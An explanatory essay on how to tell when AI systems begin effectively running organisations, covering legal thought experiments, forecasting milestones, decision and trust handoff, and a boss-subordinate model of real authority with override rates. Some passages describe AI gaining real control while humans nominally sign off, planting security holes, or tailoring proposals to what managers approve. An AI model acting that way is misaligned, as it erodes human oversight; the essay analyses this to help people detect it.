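# Can we tell when AI systems start running organisations, and should we prepare before we can?

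## What would it mean for an AI to run an organisation, and why does the date matter?

An AI system runs an organisation when the system, rather than the people around it, effectively decides what the organisation does. Legal theorists were discussing companies without people in the 1980s, long before anyone could build one. The question has become practical because companies now give AI systems decisions as well as routine tasks, and some have begun trials in which an AI system manages a small business. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said that Claude already wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing most of a company's code is not the same as running the company, but it is hard to say what else an AI system would have to do to run it, and even harder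 to identify the day that it started.

### The work of running things

In a firm that makes furniture, somebody sets the goals, such as selling to hotels instead of households. Somebody splits the money between a new workshop and a sales team, hires and dismisses staff, and signs the contracts that bind the firm. When a timber supplier goes bankrupt halfway through an order, somebody has to handle a case that no rule covers. Somebody also answers for the results. The owners can dismiss that person, and in serious cases a prosecutor can bring charges.

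An AI system can take over some of these jobs without taking over the others. *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’* (Pollio, 2026) quotes the lawyer Pablo Serdán on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a chain of actions on their own. Serdán says that agents used in trading already enter into contracts and move funds, but always inside a company with human owners. In that arrangement, people still set the goals. One can also imagine a firm where people sign everything, but the goals and the budget come from an AI system whose advice nobody has rejected in a year. That firm is probably closer to being AI-run than the trading firm, even though it looks more human from the outside.

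Answering for results is the item on the list that is difficult to apply to AI systems. Nobody can send software to prison, and dismissing it means little if the replacement is a copy. But an AI system that made every decision in a company would still seem to be running it, even if there were nobody to hold responsible. It therefore seems wrong to make being answerable for an organisation a requirement for running it.

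*Autonomy* is how far an AI system acts and decides without human involvement in a given setting. *Capability* is what the system could do if people allowed it, which may be much more than it does now. A bank may give a very capable model little autonomy by using it only to draft letters, while a crude stock-ordering script that reorders screws for years without anyone checking it has complete autonomy within that small domain. Capability can jump when a developer releases a new model, but autonomy rises when people change the permissions or stop checking. A laboratory test of the model will not detect that rise in autonomy.

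The other pair of terms applies to people as much as to machines. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision, and *real authority* is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right. An AI system can have real authority without any formal authority. Economists had modelled this separation for human bosses and subordinates well before the question arose for AI systems.

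### The Personless Corporation

For more than three decades, lawyers have used a story from Meir Dan-Cohen's 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* to test their ideas about companies. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells it. An entrepreneur named Rupert Personless and several partners set up a company to make widgets. The company grows, hires employees, opens factories and sells shares to the public. Rupert and the other founders retire, and professional managers take effective control. The company then buys back all of its shares, so that it has no owners. It also dismisses its employees and transfers all management powers to computers. The Personless Corporation continues to make widgets with no people in it.

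Dan-Cohen wrote that full automation "had little effect on the manufacture of small widgets" and did not alter the company's legal status in any important way either. After computers replaced its human managers, the company could still enforce its contracts and property rights, and it still had to perform its obligations. It also continued to support political candidates and give to local charities. Dan-Cohen concluded that an "intelligent machine" is a more honest picture of a corporation than a person is, because picturing a person lets lawyers avoid looking at how the organisation really works.

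The story also makes trouble for anyone who wants a date. When did humans stop running the company?

In the story as told, the company surely became AI-run when computers took over its management. The founders' retirement only moved control from one group of people to another. The buyback was a large change because it removed the last people the managers had to answer to, but the managers were still human. The dismissal of the workforce was the most visible step and probably the least relevant. A company with no human decision-makers is AI-run in any sense worth caring about, even if it has ten thousand human employees. A fully automated factory is not AI-run if its single owner decides everything.

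That answer is right because the transfer in the story happens all at once. A real company would more likely spread it over years. The computers might first schedule the factories, then forecast demand, then propose prices, then draft the annual budget. The managers approve each budget, at first after a long argument, some years later after an hour's reading, and eventually after a glance. Even if nobody hides anything, an observer with every document and a record of every meeting could fail to name the date, because there is no single day on which anyone transfers the power to manage. Concealment would make the date even harder to identify.

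Reyes cites the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman, who in 2011 found the metaphor of the Personless Corporation implausible because it requires a corporation without human involvement. Reyes replies that blockchain technology (shared, tamper-resistant ledgers) and machine learning make nearly real-life versions possible, and that several American states have changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through computer code. Present law is still an obstacle to a literal Personless Corporation because, as *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* observes, it requires corporate managers to be natural persons (human beings). Other scholars, including Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki, have worked out ways to build an algorithmically run company from existing legal forms. Where the requirement does apply, it guarantees that people are named on the documents but not necessarily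 that they are in charge, so the company register is a poor place to look for signs that AI has started running a company.

ECGI's *Personhood for AI coming to a jurisdiction near you* describes a range of real companies. Some merely use AI systems as tools, others use them to coordinate operations and motivate workers, and a rare few are almost fully autonomous in operations, management and ownership. The article proposes degrees of legal personhood to match this range. That may suit the law of corporate rights, but it doesn't give a date when AI starts running a company, because a company can move along the range gradually without ever reporting the change.

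### Why anyone wants a date

A *milestone* is a described state of affairs whose arrival people forecast or announce. Forecasters want one because a prediction is of little use if nobody can tell whether it came true, so the description must be precise enough to settle that. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) cites a 2015 World Economic Forum report which predicted that the first AI system would sit on a corporate board by 2026. That year is now nearly over, so we can ask whether it happened.

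If announcing an appointment is enough, the prediction had come true before it was made. In 2014 the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. Romanova lists several more appointments since then. The Polish company Dictador has a humanoid robot, Mika, as its chief executive, the Chinese firm NetDragon Websoft has an AI chief executive called Tang Yu, and an AI system named Aiden Insight observes the board of Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company without a vote. Romanova writes that no country has legislation on how such systems may operate in corporate governance, so none of these appointments clearly gives an AI a seat that the law recognises. We can also learn almost nothing from the titles about whether these systems have real authority over their companies' decisions.

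Lawmakers and companies have a different use for a date. A *threshold* is a level on some measure, or a written description, that is meant to change what people must do once it is met. Meeting one is supposed to trigger a response such as a disclosure, a pause or a new safeguard, whereas a milestone can pass without anyone having to act. Several AI developers have written thresholds for their own models into their safety policies.

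A bill in Argentina shows why the wording of a definition matters. By early June 2026 the government of President Javier Milei had sent Congress a reform of company law that would recognise "automated companies". Pollio cites a law school's summary that defines an automated company as one that can operate completely autonomously through algorithms or AI, with no need for employees in its daily operations. The word "can" makes this a test of capability. The same summary also describes the automated system as handling the decisions, which is a test of autonomy, and a company could easily meet one test and fail the other. The bill would also require such companies to identify themselves in their articles of incorporation. That is simple for a company founded to be automated, but a furniture maker that gradually becomes automated over eight years has no obvious day on which to amend its articles.

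The last reason the date matters is responsibility. When a company does harm, a court will want to know who was making the decisions at the time. Serdán sees three problems with the Argentine draft. A victim could recover no more than the company's assets and would absorb the rest of the loss. There would be no official to disqualify or prosecute. And the victim would need a court order before the code that caused the damage could be examined. Under rules like these, the date the AI took over determines whether there is a person to pursue, and a company in trouble would have a strong reason to argue for whichever date suited it.

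*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the draft's most autonomous format still needed a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The government retreated further in August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need a responsible natural or legal person (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*). Criticism continued in late September, when the reform was still only a bill and experts described it as a plan for a laboratory of "artificial impunity" (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026).

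The August change makes the date matter less. If somebody must be responsible at every moment, a court doesn't need to establish when AI systems started running the organisation. But the responsible legal person can be a company, and a named human may have no real authority over what the system does, so the requirement establishes who is responsible but not who makes the decisions.

### The dispute of November 2026

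In the last week of November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems (those far beyond human ability), and in many cases should. Supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars drive more safely than people do, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

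Executives at rival companies disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will, and that the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026,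 *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

Amodei's distinction works well enough for cars and parliaments, but companies fall somewhere in between. Forecasting demand, filling a vacancy and negotiating a lease are all tasks with a beginning and an end. A company can hand over each one on good evidence that the AI system does it better, and after enough of them find that the system governs the company, without anyone having agreed to that. Wang and Altman's position has the same problem, since refusing to hand over control does little to prevent a handover that nobody proposes. Amodei did name one case in which deployment may have to slow or stop, which is when AI systems help to develop the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. This is effectively a threshold, but applying it depends on what counts as "adequate".

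Noticing such a drift requires measurement. The share of code that an AI system writes is easy to count, and so is the *override rate*, the share of its proposals that humans reject or change. Both are *proxy measures*, quantities that stand in for what one cares about, and both can mislead. An override rate close to zero might mean that managers have stopped thinking about the proposals, or that they check each one carefully and the proposals are good.

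The later people notice that an AI system has begun running an organisation, the more months the organisation goes without safeguards. *Detection delay* is the time between when a threshold is crossed and when the people who must act recognise it. *Response time* is the time between when they decide to act and when safeguards are working. Suppose managers realise in October that an AI system has in effect been setting the budget since January. They decide at once to act, but need six months to retrain staff and rebuild their own means of checking the figures. The detection delay is nine months and the response time is six, so the company goes fifteen months without safeguards it would have wanted from the first day.

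Uncertainty about when AI systems start running organisations is therefore an argument for preparing early. If nobody can tell when this happens, anyone who waits for it before preparing may start late or not at all.

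## Where would the line be drawn, and how much does the choice of definition matter?

To say when an AI system began running an organisation, someone first has to decide what counts as running it. Forecasters have proposed several exact tests, most of them with AI companies in mind. Some concern how much an organisation would lose if its people disappeared, and others concern who makes its decisions. A firm can pass one test while failing another.

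### Taking the people away

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets out three milestones in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, all based on imagining that every human in a sector of the economy disappears. Today that would cut output by 100% in every major sector, as it would have at any time in the past. Tractors and combine harvesters do most of the heavy work on a modern farm, for example, but they would stop without people. A sector reaches *adequacy* when losing its humans would cut output by less than 100%, so that the machines would still produce something, however slowly and badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing all the humans would, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the humans left. Chess is already past supremacy, since a human paired with a computer can still draw against another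 computer, but only by deferring to the machine on every move.

The effects of removing people and of removing machines need to be measured separately, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra guesses that farms would lose well over 90% of their yield without machines and all of it without farmers. These losses add up to far more than 100%, so subtracting one from the total doesn't give the other.

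Cotra had earlier used a single cut-off, counting AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the number "pretty arbitrary" and now places the test somewhat beyond parity. The test probably is beyond parity in practice, but the definitions don't guarantee it. A firm where people and AI systems can each do nearly all of the work could pass the 25% test and fail parity if losing the people would cut output by 20% and losing the AI systems by only 10%.

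The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, bases its tests on what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) counts an AI as an *automated coder* if the leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to research. Its *superhuman AI researcher* arrives roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This test is harder to meet than one that compares AI with the company's existing staff.

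The group's earlier wording described capability. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a superhuman coder as a system that could do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The newer wording is about a company's preferences, so a company could in principle apply it to itself without first settling who the best human coder is.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes the most distant milestone. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. It would have to repair its power stations, mine quartz for silicon, etch the chips and build the robots that do all this. Being capable of this work is not enough, because if people were still running the power stations when they died, AI systems that could have run them might not get the robots working in time.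 Cotra prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks, because readers interpret phrases in definitions of AGI, such as "virtually all", in very different ways.

### Who decides, and who could do harm

These tests are a better guide to whether an organisation needs people than to whether people run it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. If those people disappeared, production would stop, so this society would not even reach adequacy, although the AI model runs everything in it. Conversely, the fully automated factory whose single owner decides everything passes adequacy, and could pass parity, without any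 AI system being in charge.

In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposed two concepts that come closer to the question of control (*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*). *Decision handoff* means letting AI systems make decisions, either openly or by keeping a human formally involved who does whatever the systems recommend. *Trust handoff* means relying on AI systems not to do you serious harm when they could.

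People can hand off trust or decisions to AI systems on a small or large scale. A programmer who lets an AI system write most of a codebase, and who would not notice a security hole planted in it, has handed off trust on a small scale. If the same programmer sets only the overall goal and accepts nearly every suggestion, they have handed off decisions on a small scale. At the largest scale, AI systems steer a whole society or have enough power to take it over.

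An organisation can hand off decisions without handing off trust, and vice versa. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a non-profit board looking for a chief executive. A candidate might be honest and follow every instruction, so that the board could always dismiss them, but have such a different attitude to risk that the board would be wrong to let them make the decisions. Conversely, a company would hand off trust but keep the decisions if it let AI systems run its network security while people made every strategic decision.

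Kokotajlo's group expects, though not confidently, that most powerful actors will hand off trust while it is still dangerous to do so, and hold on to decisions long after human involvement has stopped helping. If it is right, the date on which an AI system starts making an organisation's decisions comes too late to trigger safety measures, because the system could have done serious damage well before then. There may also be more than one such date. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI systems might later hand decisions back to people, and that humans should therefore keep their decision-making institutions in place.

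Another approach is to describe several levels of autonomy instead of drawing a single line. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates the lower levels with one AI agent, whose model and software tools stay the same, and one request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the agent helps only when asked, for example by suggesting search terms or summarising a report. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan that the user can rewrite, the two divide up the work, and the user can take over at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent does the planning and the work and asks the user for advice. The user can pause it and request changes,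 but may have no way to take over. An approver has less to do than a consultant, and an observer has less still.

Since the agent's abilities are the same throughout, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. This supports the distinction between the two terms, but the ladder is awkward for rating whole organisations because the "user" can be another AI system. An agent that takes instructions from a second agent at every step has an operator, so it sits on the lowest level even if no person has looked at either agent for a month. Every agent in a company could be rated low in this way without any human being involved.

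AI companies also divide automation into stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's work as moving from chatbots to coding agents to the present stage, in which agents delegate hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, "closing the loop", which Anthropic dates "20XX?", agents could build and train models themselves. The stages differ in how much of the work AI systems do, and a company could reach the last one whether or not people still chose what to build.

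Even the word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. A simple script that reorders screws arguably meets OpenAI's definition but clearly fails Anthropic's.

### One furniture maker under every test

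Suppose a furniture maker with both people and AI systems has an output of 100. Output would fall to 15 without the people and to 40 without the AI systems. Managers approve 98% of the AI systems' proposals, so the override rate is 2%. Cotra wrote her tests for whole sectors, but they are easy to apply to one firm.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Pass | An output of 15 is more than nothing |
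| Parity | Fail | Losing the people costs 85, losing the AI systems only 60 |
| At most a 25% slowdown | Fail | Output would fall by 85% |
| Supremacy | Fail | Output falls when the people leave |
| Self-sufficient AI | Fail | The firm needs human suppliers of timber, power and chips |
| Decision handoff | Possibly | Managers reject very little, but the figure doesn't show why |
| Trust handoff | Unknown | It depends on what damage the AI systems could do |
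| User's role | Approver | Managers sign off on proposals, at least on paper |

The firm's pass on adequacy depends on when output is measured and whose people vanish. The definition doesn't specify how long to wait, and an output of 15 in the first month might fall to zero in the sixth, when a saw breaks and nobody is there to mend it. The firm also manages 15 because the timber yard still has human staff. If the whole supply chain lost its people, the furniture maker would soon have nothing to cut.

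Whether the managers have handed decisions over to the AI depends on what its proposals cover. If they cover only deliveries and stock, while the managers choose the products and set the prices, a 98% approval rate is little evidence of a handover. If they include the annual budget, the AI may well be running the firm already, unless the managers actually check each proposal before approving it.

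The table omits a test like the one for the automated coder because the four figures are not enough to work out its result. Whether the firm would rather lose its people or its AI systems also depends on what each costs. If each unit of output brings in one unit of money, wages are 35, the AI systems cost 5 and there are no other costs, the firm would make 15 − 5 = 10 without people and 40 − 35 = 5 without AI systems. It would rather lose the people, even though it fails parity. If wages fell to 25, it would make 15 without AI systems and would rather keep the people. Tests based on preference are sensible for forecasting when companies will replace staff, but not for judging who runs a company, because a pay cut should not change that judgement.

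### Where the unclarity comes from

The furniture maker's results are confusing for several separate reasons, and people who say that the threshold is "unclear" often run them together.

The most familiar problem is the borderline case. Nobody can name the approval rate at which approval becomes a formality, just as nobody can say how many grains make a heap. A manager who rejects half of all proposals is deciding, and one who has rejected nothing for five years probably isn't. But there is no correct answer to whether the change comes at 90% or 97% approval, however much we know about the firm.

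A forum user, Onni, objected that Kokotajlo's two kinds of handoff are slippery and, loosely speaking, "unfalsifiable". Onni saw handoff as a spectrum and thought it unhelpful to treat it as an event that happens at some point in time. Onni also thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing off trust. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and most companies' boards and shareholders spend little time on oversight, but Onni noted that we wouldn't normally call this a handoff. It might be better to describe how much oversight there is, how well the checks work, and how far power is concentrated in one AI system.

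Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think the concepts were unfalsifiable, though he agreed it would be nice if they were easier to measure. He liked the comparison with employees enough to be somewhat dissatisfied with his own proposal, and asked for alternatives. Onni seems right that nobody will *discover* the moment of handoff, but people can still choose one. For example, a board could agree in advance to treat an override rate below 5% on budget decisions as a handoff, which would make a forecast about that firm falsifiable. The comparison with employees is weaker for a firm that uses many copies of a single model, because the copies might all fail in the same way without having to conspire, as employees with different interests would.

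Different scales can give different answers even when every case is clear. The furniture maker is clearly past adequacy and clearly short of parity, so whether it is over the line depends on which line is meant. Measures of AI at Anthropic differed in a similar way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, observed that AI systems probably wrote a majority of the code that the company's staff committed, while the staff reported a speed-up of only 20–40%. Both could be accurate, because the share of code written by AI is a different measure from the gain in productivity.

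Other facts exist but nobody observes them. The number 15 is one of them. The furniture maker either would or would not produce something without people, but no sensible owner would send everyone home for six months to find out. Cotra thinks the same is true of AI research. She thinks that if AI agents replaced all the humans, they would probably get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she allows that tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field slightly over years, and she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. It will be hard to tell, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that could only just do it.

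The later milestones should be easier to observe. A company that had reached supremacy could raise its output by removing its people, so it would have a strong reason to try, and its competitors would notice the results. At adequacy, the furniture maker would lose 85% of its output if it did the same. This makes early warning harder, because companies have the least reason to look for the first milestone.

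Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but the answers depend on how the question is asked. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their own work faster, and by October 2026 the reported speed-up had reached 12 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI models. He suspects that the researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT 5.2. On Tadepalli's assumptions, this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. OpenAI's question compared new AI with old AI rather than with no AI, so it should produce a lower number. Still, the difference between 7 and 1.3 is large enough to suggest that at least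 one way of asking is misleading.

Someone who knew every fact about the furniture maker would still have to choose which facts the definition should depend on. For a government worried about jobs, parity is a natural line. A court that wants to know who made a harmful decision should look at decision handoff, and a security official should look at trust handoff. A clear purpose gives a reason to choose one definition over another, but people with different purposes can argue for years while agreeing on every fact about the firm. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a claim by the policy writer Dean Ball that the model Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra disagreed, noting that the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but did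 not think the argument over the word was the most interesting one to have.

Better measurement helps only with the facts we haven't observed. Companies and regulators still have to decide how to treat borderline cases and which of several scales to use, and waiting for more evidence won't settle either question.

### What wording does to a forecast

Cotra writes that, for forecasts only a few years out, changing the definition of powerful AI "can easily double or triple your median forecast". For AI research, she guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years of writing, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, so the wait is about two, four or five years depending on the milestone. She expected all three milestones to come later for AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants.

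Wording had a much larger effect in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. *What to do if you take AGI seriously* reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but for machines being able to take over every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. It is hard to see how this 69-year gap could reflect beliefs about technology. Both questions were about what machines could do, regardless of whether anyone adopted them, and machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, since jobs are made up of tasks. The forecasts themselves are now out of date, but the gap is a good reason to be suspicious of any forecast that comes without its exact question.

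A forecast can also be so loosely worded that nobody can check it. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. To make this testable, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed that such systems should be able to automate AI research almost entirely, do the same for remote scientific work within most companies, and automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The prediction would be false if AI systems obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. Before the rapid progress of 2026, Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It also expected that employees of AI companies could judge the AI research criterion fairly easily, but that outsiders might have to wait if companies didn't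 release their best models.

Where the line is drawn matters less when the possible lines all lie on one scale and the quantity being measured is growing exponentially. The August 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues includes a simple model based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. In the median case of the group's full model, the automated coder arrives at an uplift of 32, but using that threshold in the simple model adds less than four months. The choice of what to measure, such as coding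 speed or control over decisions, therefore deserves much more debate than the choice between 20 and 32.

People who share a definition can also disagree widely about timing. Cotra thought in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate for the same milestone is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He thinks robots will become cheap, durable and easy to repair much later than she expects. They agree that weaker versions of the milestone would come first. Lee thinks a society run by AI, with people doing the physical work, could be possible a decade or more before robots can cost-effectively do everything people do. However, he thinks it would need tens of millions of people, not the thousand Cotra suggested.

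New evidence can move a forecast date a long way even when the definition stays the same. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, while his co-authors Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland gave January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

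In November the group changed its forecasts much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the authors forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development a lot. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that *top-expert-dominating AI*, their term for AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

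The AI Futures Project puts the two milestones close together in this forecast because it expects AI researchers to speed up the work that leads from one to the other. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence has no bearing on that step. Progress outside AI research might depend on collecting data that faster AI research cannot supply, so the second milestone could come long after the first. How much the choice of definition matters is therefore in dispute. Confusing the two milestones leads to an error of months if the AI Futures Project is right, but the error could be far larger if Tadepalli's worry is correct.

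Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and asks for plans that would work whether it arrives that year or later. He agrees that AI will not begin to improve itself in earnest at a fixed time like "8:52am on a Tuesday", but thinks it is still useful to talk about a point by which this has clearly begun. He also distinguishes several things people mean by AI timelines, including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the point at which people are functionally out of the loop in AI research.

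Only the last of these is about who runs the research, and the AI Futures Project's dates are for what AI systems can do. A company could have AI systems good enough to replace all its researchers and still have people choose every project. It could also let weaker systems choose the projects years earlier, because its managers were busy and the suggestions were usually fine. So we can't tell from a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 when a company would hand over its decisions.

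## Who is really deciding when humans still sign off?

A company can hand its decisions to an AI system without changing who signs them. The same thing happens in companies run entirely by people: shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this with a model of a boss and a subordinate. The paper isn't about AI, but its model helps explain how a manager can lose control while keeping every right to decide.

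### How control moves while the rules stay the same

The boss, whom economists call the principal, has formal authority over a decision. The subordinate, or agent, looks into the options and recommends one. Suppose the furniture maker's manager is the principal, an AI system is the agent, and the decision is which range of chairs to launch next year. At first, all the ranges look alike to both of them. At least one would lose the firm a lot of money, so a manager who knew nothing about the ranges would rather launch none than pick one at random.

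The manager studies the options. With probability *E* she learns what each would bring in, and otherwise she learns nothing. The AI system likewise becomes informed with probability *e*. If the manager is informed, she picks the range she likes best, whatever the AI system recommends. If only the AI system is informed, she accepts its recommendation. This is sensible in the model because the AI system's favourite is worth something to her on average, while her own guess could be disastrous. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead.

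The manager therefore decides with probability *E*, and the AI system decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Aghion and Tirole say that an agent has real authority when an uninformed principal approves its proposal. Suppose that over several years the AI system gets better at choosing chairs and the manager spends less time on them.

| | *E* | *e* | Manager decides | AI system decides | Nothing goes ahead |
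|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Later | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Later still | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The manager's formal authority doesn't change. She can reject any proposal, and the firm launches nothing without her signature. But the AI system's share of the decisions that go ahead rises from 25% to about 95%. It passes one half between the first two rows, and nobody in the firm would have reason to notice. This is a decision handoff in which a human stays formally involved.

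The manager has not necessarily been lazy, because studying chairs becomes less worthwhile for her as the AI system improves. Let *B* be the profit from her favourite range, and let α be the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the agent's favourite, which measures how closely their aims agree. She gets *B* if she is informed and can expect only α*eB* if she isn't, so being informed is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her. If *B* is £100,000 and α is 0.9, that value falls from £55,000 when *e* is 0.5 to £11,800 when *e* is 0.98. If α were 0.5, being informed would still be worth £51,000 when *e* is 0.98, and she would have a good reason to keep studying.

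Overload has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss with several identical subordinates, where the effort of supervising them depends on how much attention she gives them in total. If adding subordinates doesn't change how good each one is, she does best to keep her total attention constant and divide it among them. A manager who would be informed about 60% of the decisions with one AI system would then be informed about 6% with ten. Urgency also makes her check less, because a long investigation uses up time in which the product could be sold. Companies that use AI systems are likely to have both problems, since they can give one manager many systems, each of which can write proposals faster than she can read them.

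Some of the model fits AI systems badly. Aghion and Tirole's subordinates work harder when the boss is less likely to overrule them, because they benefit from getting their own way, whereas an AI system may improve simply because its developer has released a new version. The formula (1 − *E*)*e* holds in either case. A more serious limit, which Aghion and Tirole note, is that an uninformed boss may still have some power. If certain projects would lose her money and the agent can prove which ones, she can refuse to sign until it shows that its proposal isn't one of them. A manager who couldn't draw up a budget herself might still insist on proof that the firm could pay its wages under the proposed one.

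The model also assumes that the manager knows α, which measures how far the AI system's aims differ from her own. A real manager has to guess this. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, treat both the system's aims and its accuracy as uncertain. They find that it can be rational to delegate one kind of decision to a system with rather different aims if the system is accurate enough. Delegating every kind of decision has a far more demanding condition, which is roughly that the manager would agree with the system's preferences once she learned what it believed and valued. A manager with good reasons to approve delivery schedules unread therefore needs separate reasons to approve the budget unread.

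### Two managers with the same override rate

The probability *E* would be useful to know for any company, but nobody can get it directly from the company's records. The obvious substitute is the override rate, which is 2% for the furniture maker.

Suppose the AI system makes 1,000 proposals in a year and the manager rejects 20. She may have checked all 1,000 carefully, or she may have opened only 40, rejected half of those and approved the other 960 unread. The override rate is 2% either way, but *E* is close to 1 in the first case and about 0.04 in the second.

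If the hasty manager randomly chose which 40 proposals to read, she probably approved about 480 others that she would have rejected had she read them. If she chose the 40 because they looked odd, the other 960 may all be good and she may be using her time well. We can't tell from the override rate how she chose.

Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to measure real authority, including counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates. They warn that this count needs correcting for self-censorship, because a subordinate who knows that the boss will reject a project doesn't propose it. An AI system with access to past approvals could end up doing the same, proposing only what its manager tends to approve. In that case, a very low override rate might mean that the manager's preferences govern everything the system proposes, although such a rate is usually taken as a sign that the system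 is in control.

### Planting errors among the proposals

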